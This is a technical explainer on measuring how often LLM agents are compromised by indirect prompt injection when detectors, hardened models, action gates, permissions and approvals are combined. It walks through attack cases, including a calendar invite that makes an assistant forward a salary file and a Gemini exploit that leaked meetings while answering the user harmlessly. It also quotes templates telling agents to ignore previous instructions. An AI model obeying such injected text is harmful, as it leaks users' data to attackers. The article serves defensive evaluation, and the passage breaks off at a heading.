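# Measuring how often LLM agents are compromised when several defences work together

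## What an agent compromise is and which defences stand in its way

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model carries out a user's task by operating software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a file, book a hotel or transfer money. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, through incoming email, web pages and shared documents. A stranger who writes instructions into such material can sometimes get the agent to follow them instead of the user's, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Developers use several defences at once, but they often publish a separate score for each, which doesn't show how often an attack gets past all of them.

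The model has no direct access to the mailbox and only writes text. When part of that text has the format of a tool call (a tool's name plus the details it needs, such as a recipient and a message), the surrounding program executes the call and adds the result, the tool output, to the text that the model works from. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop. The user's query leads to a first set of tool calls, their output leads to the next set, and so on until the model makes no further call or reaches a maximum number of rounds. A run is one complete execution of a user's task.

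*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. Nothing in that input reliably marks a sentence from a stranger's email as data rather than an instruction. An indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing an attacker's instruction in content the agent will read. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious prompt. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the indirect technique to phishing, with the model in place of the person who falls for the email.

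### A calendar invitation that asks for a file

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, an article on guidance from the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud division, warns against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An assistant that reads its user's mail and calendar, can search the user's files and can send messages has all three, and it needs them to do its job well.

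An attacker sends the user a meeting invitation. Its description field contains a plausible agenda, followed by a request to find the current salary spreadsheet and forward it to an outside address. When the user later asks what meetings are on today, the assistant calls its calendar tool, and the output includes the description. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it calls the file search tool, which returns the spreadsheet, and then calls the messaging tool to send the spreadsheet to the attacker's address. It then tells the user about the meetings.

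Injected text need not look like an attack. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) includes a sample calendar output with an event that has a start time, a meeting room, three participants and a description, which begins by introducing a first meeting with clients. The injection is a to-do note in the same description that asks for a short email to be sent to a Gmail address.

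Researchers have carried out attacks of this kind on real products. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used invitations, emails and shared documents to redirect Google's Gemini assistants when users asked about their messages or events. A later case, reported in The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), is even closer to the example. The security company Miggo planted a prompt in an invitation's description, and an innocent question about the day's schedule set it off. Gemini summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company calendar set-ups, the attacker could read the new event. The attack no longer works.

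### What counts as a compromise

From here on, "compromise" means an effect in the world that an attacker's instruction caused and the user did not authorise, such as the spreadsheet being sent outside the company or money leaving the account. The calendar attack can have several outcomes that look alarming but are not compromises.

The assistant may read the injection in the description and still only list the meetings. It may instead reply that it has forwarded the spreadsheet without ever having called the messaging tool, and a tester who grades replies would record a successful attack although no file moved. Or it may call the messaging tool with exactly the arguments the attacker wanted, only for a later check to refuse the call. A test of the model alone would rightly count that run as a failure of the model, while a test of the whole system would count it as a success for the defences.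 Two developers can therefore report very different numbers for the same behaviour if they measure at different stages.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent wasn't compromised because its reply looks normal. In the Gemini case, the user saw an ordinary answer, but the data had been placed in a new event. The reply itself can also leak data. If it contains an image whose web address includes private text, displaying the image sends that text to whoever runs the server. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Gemini prevents this by refusing to display external images. It is therefore safe to classify an outcome as "words only" only when nothing downstream acts on the reply.

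### The layers on the path of the attack

Each defence is a layer, and the stack is the ordered set of layers that the developer deploys. Ji and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before the model processes the outside data, during that processing, or after the model has proposed an action. The calendar attack encounters them in roughly that order.

The first defence is a detector, a classifier that checks the text of the event description before it reaches the model and can stop the attack by removing that text or halting the run. Google's classifiers can block the whole response, drop only the offending email or file, or let everything through. Developers score detectors by the share of malicious texts they flag and the share of harmless ones they flag by mistake. A detector does not check what the agent does next, which matters when the injection is a polite request that would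 be harmless in another setting. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says such filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI's example is an email about restructuring materials that reads like office routine and tells the assistant it has full authorisation to submit an employee's details. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request.

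If the description gets through, the next layer is the model itself, which developers harden by training it to ignore instructions in tool outputs. A hardened model receives both the user's question and the injected request, and it can stop the attack by answering only the question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposes them during training to injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for refusing to comply. Google does something similar and also surrounds outside content with reminders to stick to the user's task. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. This is the company's own account, and it leaves out attacks the company does not know about, which matter most for measuring compromise.

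If the model goes along with the request and proposes to send the spreadsheet, an action gate checks the proposed call, including its recipient and attachment, and can allow it, block it or pass it to a person. Some gates are fixed rules and some are models. OpenAI's gate, Safe Url, checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If so, it either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The SANS and Amazon guidance favours a stricter default, in which a policy engine evaluates every tool call and refuses any that no rule permits. Any gate has difficulty telling an attack from a legitimate request, such as "send the contract to our lawyer", because the two produce similar calls. A gate also has to cover the channels through which data can leave. One that checked only outgoing messages would have missed Gemini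 writing a calendar event.

Permission limits do not depend on anyone recognising an attack. They sit outside the model, check only which tool, data or destination a call involves, and can stop any call outside the allowed set. If the assistant's file search cannot open the salary folder, or its messaging tool delivers only to colleagues, the calendar attack fails even when the model fully follows the attacker's instructions. Anthropic says that training and classifiers only shape what an agent tends to do, while limits on its environment set a hard boundary on what it can reach. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists least privilege, the principle behind these limits, among the measures that organisations have begun to apply to agents. Permission limits also make an agent less useful. Blocking mail to addresses outside the company, for example, stops an assistant from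 leaking files to them by mail but also prevents it from answering customers that way.

The last defence is human approval. The user sees a description of the action and can refuse it. In the example, this defence depends on someone who asked about Thursday's meetings noticing a request to email a spreadsheet. They might, but people who face many such prompts stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure is only suggestive, because most of those prompts probably concerned routine commands that users were right to approve, and Anthropic published it while arguing for replacing manual review with an automatic gate.

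Real stacks combine all of these. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists fixed policies, trained classifiers, defences built on prompted LLMs and a hardened model. Gavish says that Google tests a change by simulating attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the new defence on and then off, and that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. OpenAI took the same view in December 2025, calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

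### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Much of the published evidence on these layers comes from one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank) with a total of 74 working tools. It has 97 user tasks, such as summarising the appointments on a given day, and 27 injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending a security code to an outside address. Each user task is paired with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks make 240 pairs, and the four settings together make 629.

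In each pair, the agent works on the user task, and the injection is placed where the agent is likely to look. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the injected text sits inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, instead of being appended to a tool's response. When the run ends, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

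The environment yields three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task with no malicious side effects. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The utility figures matter because an agent that refuses to do anything has an ASR of zero. They also help distinguish resistance to attack from incompetence, since either can produce a low ASR. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had redirected them.

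The ASR is close to a count of compromises, but it misses some. One travel task requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. Its success rate was 0%, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often completed one of the two actions. The user had authorised neither, so those runs were compromises by the definition above, but the ASR did not count them.

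An ASR also depends on the attack. When Ji and colleagues ran AgentDojo on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with no added defence, injections written as a plain to-do note succeeded 3.66% of the time. Injections with the same goals succeeded 47.69% of the time when written as an important message that the agent must deal with first. An ASR of 4% therefore means little without knowing the attack, which defence layers were on and how many tries the attacker had.

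Researchers still use the environment, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in it. But the rates from 2024 are out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026: no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

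### From attacks in a test to compromises in use

Every pair in AgentDojo contains an attack, but most runs in ordinary use don't. The field compromise rate, meaning compromises per run in real use, is the share of runs that contain an attack multiplied by the share of those attacks that succeed. As a hypothetical example, if one run in 10,000 contained an injection and 2% of injections succeeded, a million runs would produce two compromises. If attackers sent ten times as many injections, the same number of runs would produce twenty, even though the agent's ASR hadn't changed.

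The second factor can differ from a benchmark's ASR because real attackers choose their own wording and targets, and may be less persistent than the testers or much more so. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model. This is strong evidence that a large group of determined attackers will find an attack that works. But we can't use it to estimate how often an agent is compromised when a user asks about Thursday's meetings, because the contest didn't measure how many real invitations carry an attack or how good those attacks are.

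The owner of the calendar assistant may have a good score for each layer: the detector on a set of known injections, the model on AgentDojo, and the gate on a list of forbidden actions. But none of those tests followed one invitation all the way to the spreadsheet, so the owner can't tell from the scores how often the file would still get out.

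## What a detector's score says about the text an agent reads

A detector gives a score to each piece of text it checks, such as the output of the calendar tool. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the text looks more like an attack. The developer sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the detector flags any text that scores above it.

Most detectors are small language models trained on examples labelled harmless or malicious. Others are probes, which classify the internal activations of a larger model while it processes the text. Developers can also use a general-purpose LLM as a judge, by asking it whether the text contains an attack and taking the probability that it answers "Yes" as the score.

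The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold. "Detection at 1% FPR" is the detection rate at the threshold where the detector flags 1% of harmless items.

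Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, in *PromptShield*. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the injections in their test set and flagged 2.9% of the harmless items. They had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to lower the false positive rate to about 1%, and the detector then caught 12.8% of the injections. Meta had reported 71% detection at a 1% false positive rate on its own test data. A detection rate therefore depends on the test texts as well as the detector, and it means little unless you know what those texts were.

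Someone also has to decide which texts count as malicious. *PIShield* (2025), which presents a detector built on a model's internal representations, lists among its limitations that harmless instructions in the data can trigger the detector, and that the line between harmless and injected instructions is often ambiguous. Work email is full of instructions such as "Please send me the updated budget before Friday", which is an ordinary request from a colleague but could be the entire attack if a stranger sent it. A test set without such email will give a lower false positive rate than the user's inbox would.

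### Why accuracy and the area under the curve can mislead

Testers often use a set that is half malicious and half harmless. On such a set, a detector that flags 95% of the malicious items and 5% of the harmless ones has an accuracy of 95%. But if only one item in 10,000 were malicious in real use, the same detector would flag over 500 harmless items for every attack it caught. Accuracy is also misleading on a test set with realistic proportions, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

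The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has the advantage of not requiring a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But it averages the detection rate over every FPR from 0% to 100%, although hardly anyone would deploy a detector that flags even a tenth of harmless text. The part of the curve below 1% FPR can add at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector that caught nothing until its FPR passed 1% could still have an AUC of 0.99.

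Real detectors have the same problem in a milder form. In the tests by Jacob and colleagues, Prompt Guard had the highest AUC of the existing detectors, at 0.874, but caught 12.8% of injections at 1% FPR, while InjecGuard, with an AUC of only 0.765, caught 20.4%. Of the detectors they trained themselves, one based on DeBERTa had an AUC of 0.976 and caught 43.2% at 1% FPR, while one based on FLAN-T5 had a slightly lower AUC of 0.971 but caught 70.7%. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.998. It caught 94.8% of injections at 1% FPR, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%, so a developer who needed a false positive rate that low would miss about half of the attacks.

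The 94.8% doesn't carry over directly to an agent. The PromptShield benchmark consists of chatbot questions and single prompts with some data attached, and it contains no tool calls. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the evaluation data, and they acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. One of their experiments shows that a threshold can miss its target on a different kind of text. They trained a version of the detector without chatbot conversations and set its threshold for an FPR of 0.05% on prompts from applications. On conversations, the same threshold produced an FPR of 0.32%, over six times the target.

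### When one output in 10,000 carries an attack

The argument for worrying so much about false positives is older than LLMs. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made it about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. If p is the share of items that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the FPR, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

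p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If 100 of a million tool outputs (1 in 10,000) contain an injection, a detector with 80% detection and a 1% false positive rate (FPR) flags 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless outputs, which is 9,999. Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms, or 0.8%, are real. Catching every injection would raise this share only to 1.0%, because there would still be 9,999 false alarms. With detection still at 80%, reducing the FPR to 0.1% would raise the share to 7.4%, and reducing it to 0.01% would raise it to 44%. The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and measurements of real traffic come later.

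Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even an FPR of one in a thousand would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real if the detector caught both intrusions. There were no experiments on how security staff respond to this, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that most people stop trusting an alarm long before that point, probably by the time half its alerts are false. Users who have to review flagged emails would probably respond the same way, as they already do with permission prompts.

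Some products silently drop flagged outputs instead of alerting a person. Nobody gets tired of alarms in that case, but the developer should worry about how many harmless outputs the agent loses. The formula also doesn't measure the detector's effect on security. In the example, the detector missed 20 of the 100 injections, and it would miss the same share at any base rate. The developer could truthfully claim that 99.998% of the outputs that reached the agent were clean, but 99.99% were already clean before the detector ran.

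### From one output to a whole run

An agent usually reads many outputs in a run, and a false alarm on any of them can make the user's task fail. If the detector's errors are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the false-positive rate (FPR) per output and n is the number of outputs in the run. With 20 outputs and a 1% FPR, that is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To keep false alarms to 1% of such runs, the developer would need an FPR of about 0.05% per output. At that FPR, the best PromptShield detector caught fewer than half of the injections.

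Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, an FPR of 1% could affect as few as 1% of 20-output runs, if the false alarms were all concentrated in the same runs, or as many as 20%, if no run had more than one. Errors also repeat, because a detector normally gives the same text the same score every time. If it flags a tool's standard confirmation message, every run that uses the tool fails. An average failure rate of 18% could then mean that some tasks never work and many others always do, rather than that every task fails at random about one time in six.

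### Fifteen detectors on the outputs of an agent's tools

The best evidence on how detectors handle this kind of text comes from Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), which evaluated two LLM judges and fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026. Most of the detectors were popular downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and some were newer models designed for agents. The judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were fairly small general-purpose models that saw the user's request along with the tool output.

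AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for every user task. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran these calls without a language model and with no injection in the environment, and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The same procedure produced another 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks in tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

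To produce the injected outputs, Liu placed an attack at every point in the AgentDojo environment where an attacker could write, and replayed the same calls. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from the same call's output in the clean replay. Liu had first searched each output for the attack's text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output, so the search missed every output that carried the "important message" attack and labelled them all harmless. Correct detections of these outputs would then have counted as false positives.

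Tau-bench has no built-in injection points, so Liu added attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark to the shop catalogue's product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. The third test set came from BIPIA, a benchmark that developers have used to compare detectors. It hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The table gives the detection rate at 1% FPR on each set for a selection of the detectors. It also gives the share of harmless tasks that each detector would block at its default threshold by flagging at least one output. The detection rates use a different threshold, so a row doesn't describe a single deployment.

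| Detector | BIPIA, detected | AgentDojo, detected | Tau-bench, detected | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Tau-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
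| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% | not reported | 9.0% |
| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | not reported | 9.6% |

PIGuard is by far the best detector on BIPIA but close to useless on AgentDojo at the same FPR. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai compared nine open detectors in 2025, relying on BIPIA's email and table tasks, and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. Liu also found that InjecGuard returns exactly the same scores as PIGuard, so the two appear to be one model under two names. If so, the 20.4% that Jacob and colleagues measured for InjecGuard also applies to PIGuard, and the detector has caught 2%, 20%, 53% and 95% of injections at 1% FPR on four different test sets.

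The AgentDojo result also shows how much the choice of measure matters. PIGuard's AUC there is 0.83, but at its default threshold it catches 73.1% of the injections and flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Some harmless outputs evidently score as high as the attacks do. For example, the tool that changes a user's password returns a short message saying that the password was updated. PIGuard gives this message a score of 1.00, so no threshold can separate attacks from text like it.

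Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether a detector's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks order every pair of detectors the same way, and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. For detection at a 1% false-positive rate, it is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and tau-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and tau-bench, which means the two agent benchmarks agree on roughly 64% of pairs. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore probably a poor guide to the ranking on another, though these results don't show that it has no predictive value.

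False positive rates (FPRs) are more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, so about five in six pairs of detectors rank in the same order on both. But a detector's FPR on ordinary prose doesn't predict its FPR on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, compared to 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of tau-bench's. Developers can measure the FPR on tool outputs themselves, since harmless outputs are the only test data they can produce in any quantity from their own product without guessing what attackers will write.

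### The blocked tasks and the independence formula

Liu's data also provide a check on the formula for false alarms per run. An AgentDojo task has 3.5 outputs on average, and a tau-bench task has 2.3. PIGuard flags 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, so the formula predicts that it blocks 70% of tasks, but Liu measured 59.8%. For ProtectAI v2, the formula predicts 71% on AgentDojo, close to the measured 69.1%, but 92% on tau-bench, where Liu measured 80.3%. The gap is largest for the original Prompt Guard, with 74% predicted and 53.6% measured. The predicted and measured shares hardly differ for detectors with an FPR of a few per cent. For ProtectAI v1 on AgentDojo, for example, they are 11.7% and 12.4%.

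The formula usually overstates the damage from false alarms, though not by enough to make it useless. One reason is that false alarms cluster in the same tasks. Another is that tasks differ in length, and using the average length gives too high a result because a long task with three false alarms is still blocked only once.

However, these tasks are very short. Horizon-Labs flags 0.7% of tau-bench's harmless outputs and blocks 1.6% of the tasks. If each task had 20 outputs, the formula would put the share of tasks blocked at 13%. On AgentDojo it flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs. Even if those outputs were independent, which they aren't quite, that result would be compatible with an FPR of up to about 0.9%, at which the detector would block 16% of 20-output runs. A developer who wants to show that long runs will rarely fail needs to test the detector on thousands of harmless outputs.

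Small samples affect the detection rates too. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the evaluation. The AgentDojo set has 585 of these, so its threshold depends on the six or so with the highest scores. This makes the Llama judge's 55.3% detection rate unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 26.6% to 75.2%. Choosing the threshold on the test data also favours the detectors, since a real developer has to choose one before knowing what the traffic will look like.

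The study uses only static attacks from public benchmarks. Attackers who adapt to a detector would lower the detection rates, so Liu treats them as upper bounds. The environments are simulations with tidy records, whereas real agents also read web pages and long documents. Formatting alone can make a large difference. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs reduced PIGuard's FPR at the default threshold from 20.0% to 6.7% without reducing detection, but at 1% FPR PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks. Liu had an AI assistant write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, which is a reason for some caution. However, the scripts are public and rebuild every test set, so others can check the numbers.

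### What the detectors had seen in training

Liu explains the changing ranks by arguing that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data. PIGuard's published training set includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, and none from the test half. Testing only on the unseen half lowered PIGuard's detection at 1% FPR from 97.9% to 95.1%. Both halves come from the same generator and sit inside the same kinds of emails and tables, so although the small drop suggests that PIGuard hadn't memorised the answers, it is weak evidence of how well PIGuard would detect attacks in other kinds of text.

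PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On tau-bench, where all 62 attacks appear in the same place, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the nine others. Nine attacks is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's text helped PIGuard detect it inside a tool output.

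Horizon-Labs fits the explanation too. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. It has the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and none of AgentDojo's templates in the five relevant public sources. It also caught 87.9% of AgentDojo injections when Liu switched to five other attack templates.

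The rest of the evidence is mixed. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it catches only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no such data, does reasonably well on both agent benchmarks with hardly any false alarms. Liu suggests that Prismor does well on AgentDojo because its attack templates, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, resemble the direct injections in Prismor's training data. This is plausible, but Liu proposed it after seeing the results. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have training data disclosed in enough detail to audit, and Liu's searches could find only exact copies. There is strong reason to distrust a benchmark that resembles a detector's training data, but less reason to choose a detector because of its training data, and a developer who does so would still have to test it.

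An overall detection rate can also hide poor detection of a particular type of attack. One group of injections in BIPIA asks for harmless tasks unrelated to the user's request. At 1% FPR, PIGuard catches 93% of these, the next best approach catches 39%, and the others catch 20% or less. Many of these injections wouldn't count as compromises here, because an irrelevant answer doesn't move files or money. The AgentDojo attacks all try to trigger an action, so detection rates on them are more relevant to the spreadsheet in the calendar example.

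### Moving a detector to a new dataset

The detectors in Liu's study differ in many ways apart from their training data, so it is hard to isolate the cause. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, had more control because he trained the classifiers himself. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, including emails, ordinary chatbot prompts, indirect injections, jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests, and trained probes on the activations of several open models. He first used the usual method of mixing all the datasets and holding back a random portion for testing, and a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when he tested on each dataset after training only on the others. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

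The likely reason for the drop is that many of these datasets are either all malicious or all harmless. A classifier can then do well by learning to recognise a text's source, for example by treating anything formatted like a company email as harmless. Fomin showed that a simple classifier could identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. He acknowledges that he didn't prove this causes the drop. Removing the features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUC, and none of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

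The change in false positives on email is especially relevant to an assistant that reads a mailbox. When the training data included examples from the Enron corpus, a large collection of company emails, the probe correctly passed 99.2% of other Enron emails. When Fomin left the corpus out, the probe passed only 82.6%, so its FPR rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two figures come from somewhat different samples of the corpus, but that can hardly explain a twentyfold increase. The best threshold for a held-out dataset also varied, from 0.01 to 0.73, so a threshold that worked in the developer's test may be badly wrong for a particular company's mail.

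Fomin, like Liu, found that transfer is unpredictable. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks without having trained on them, while one on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, even though both had an AUC above 0.99 in the usual test. Fomin measured only the effect of changing the text, without attackers who try to evade the probe, so developers would see this drop even with unsophisticated attackers.

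### PromptArmor's error rates below 1%

LLM judges can partly avoid the training-data problem because they need no labelled attacks, but their results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, it detected 11.0% of indirect injections with a plain prompt and 93.0% with a prompt that cast it as a security analyst. The second prompt also raised the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%, and the judge flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, so much of the apparent improvement came from flagging text indiscriminately.

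*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results with stronger models. PromptArmor asks an LLM to check whether a tool output contains an injection and, if so, to extract it. Ordinary code then deletes the matching passage and passes the rest to the agent. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o flagged 0.07% of clean outputs and missed 0.23% of injected ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 0.56% and missed 0.13%, and o4-mini flagged 0.34% and missed 0.47%. Nothing in Liu's table comes close to a detection rate above 99% at such a low FPR, and the two judges there caught 55% to 57% on the same benchmark.

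Model size probably explains part of the difference. Liu's judges had 7 and 8 billion parameters. When Shi and colleagues ran PromptArmor with Qwen3 models, the 8-billion-parameter version missed 26.6% of injections, or 15.8% when it could reason before answering, while the 32-billion version made almost no errors. The older GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% at first, apparently because it lacked a definition of prompt injection. After Shi and colleagues added one to the prompt, it missed 15.7%, but its FPR rose from 0.06% to 11.2%.

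Word-for-word recall of AgentDojo from training is an unlikely explanation for the stronger models' results. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginnings of AgentDojo's texts, only 3.5% of its completions were similar enough to the originals to count as memorised. A model could still have learned from public discussions what AgentDojo's attacks look like. Shi and colleagues' measurements also have some independent support. They tested a DeBERTa classifier from ProtectAI for comparison and found an FPR of 28.4% on AgentDojo's outputs, close to the 30.1% that Liu later found for what appears to be the same model.

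Low error rates per output still add up over a run. If errors are independent across outputs, GPT-4.1's false positive rate of 0.56% would cause at least one false alarm in about 11% of harmless runs with 20 outputs, and GPT-4o's rate of 0.07% would do so in about 1.4%. A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that stops the run, because PromptArmor deletes only the passage it flags, but the agent won't see that passage even if it is a legitimate request, such as a colleague asking to move a meeting.

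The main limit is that the miss rates are averages over only four fixed attack templates. Each template tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, imitates a system message, or announces an important message, in one case with the user's name and the model's name added. Shi and colleagues also ran an automated search for templates that would evade PromptArmor, and it remained effective, though the value of that result depends on the strength of the attacker. All four fixed templates are more conspicuous than OpenAI's example of a routine-looking email about restructuring materials. An error rate below 1% on them is good evidence that a strong LLM can spot an injection that looks like one. It doesn't show how often the same LLM would flag an agenda sent to the calendar assistant that ends with a polite request to forward the salary spreadsheet.

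## From a missed injection to a completed attack

If a detector misses the polite request in the calendar invitation, the salary spreadsheet is still inside the company. The attack succeeds only if the assistant then acts on the request, the messaging tool accepts the call, and the file reaches the attacker. A detection rate doesn't measure whether these later steps happen.

### One attempt as a chain of stages

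An attempt ends in a compromise only if the agent reads the injection, the detector misses it, the model follows it, the system allows the resulting action, and the action has the effect the attacker wanted. If the attacker gets one attempt, the ASR is the product of five probabilities:

ASR = P(read) × P(missed | read) × P(followed | read, missed) × P(allowed | read, missed, followed) × P(effect | read, missed, followed, allowed)

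The vertical bar means "given". Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 invitations and the assistant reads 800 of them, because some users never ask about that day. The detector misses 200 of the 800, and the model follows 40 of those 200. The action gate allows 10 of the 40 resulting calls, and 8 of the 10 deliver the right file. The ASR is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.8%.

Each probability in the formula must be measured on the attacks that survived the earlier stages, so the stages don't need to be independent. A developer might test the gate on a list of obviously forbidden calls and find that it allows only 5% of them. That figure can't replace the 25% in the example, because the 40 calls that reach the gate come from injections that got past both the detector and the model, and many of those calls probably look like ordinary office work.

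Testers sometimes force an attack past an early stage to study a later one. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of the OpenClaw agent, separates attacks into a phase in which the agent saves the attacker's content and a phase in which it acts on that content. When the first phase didn't always succeed, the researchers put the poisoned content into the agent's files themselves, for example by listing an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. This let them measure the second phase separately, but the test may include content that the agent would have refused to save. Multiplying the two phases' success rates gives the correct overall rate only if such content is as likely to cause harm as the content the agent accepts.

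An injection may also never reach the agent. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a test program that had failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injections but still counted each one as an attack. An undelivered injection can't succeed, so this fault would normally make an agent look safer than it is. However, the program also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if it did so for the user's own task. On one set of recorded runs, this rule gave an ASR of 21.7%, compared to 1.2% when Shaw checked what the agent had done with the tool. The program had reported an ASR of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. With both faults fixed, the model read the injected content in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none.

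### What a detection rate alone permits

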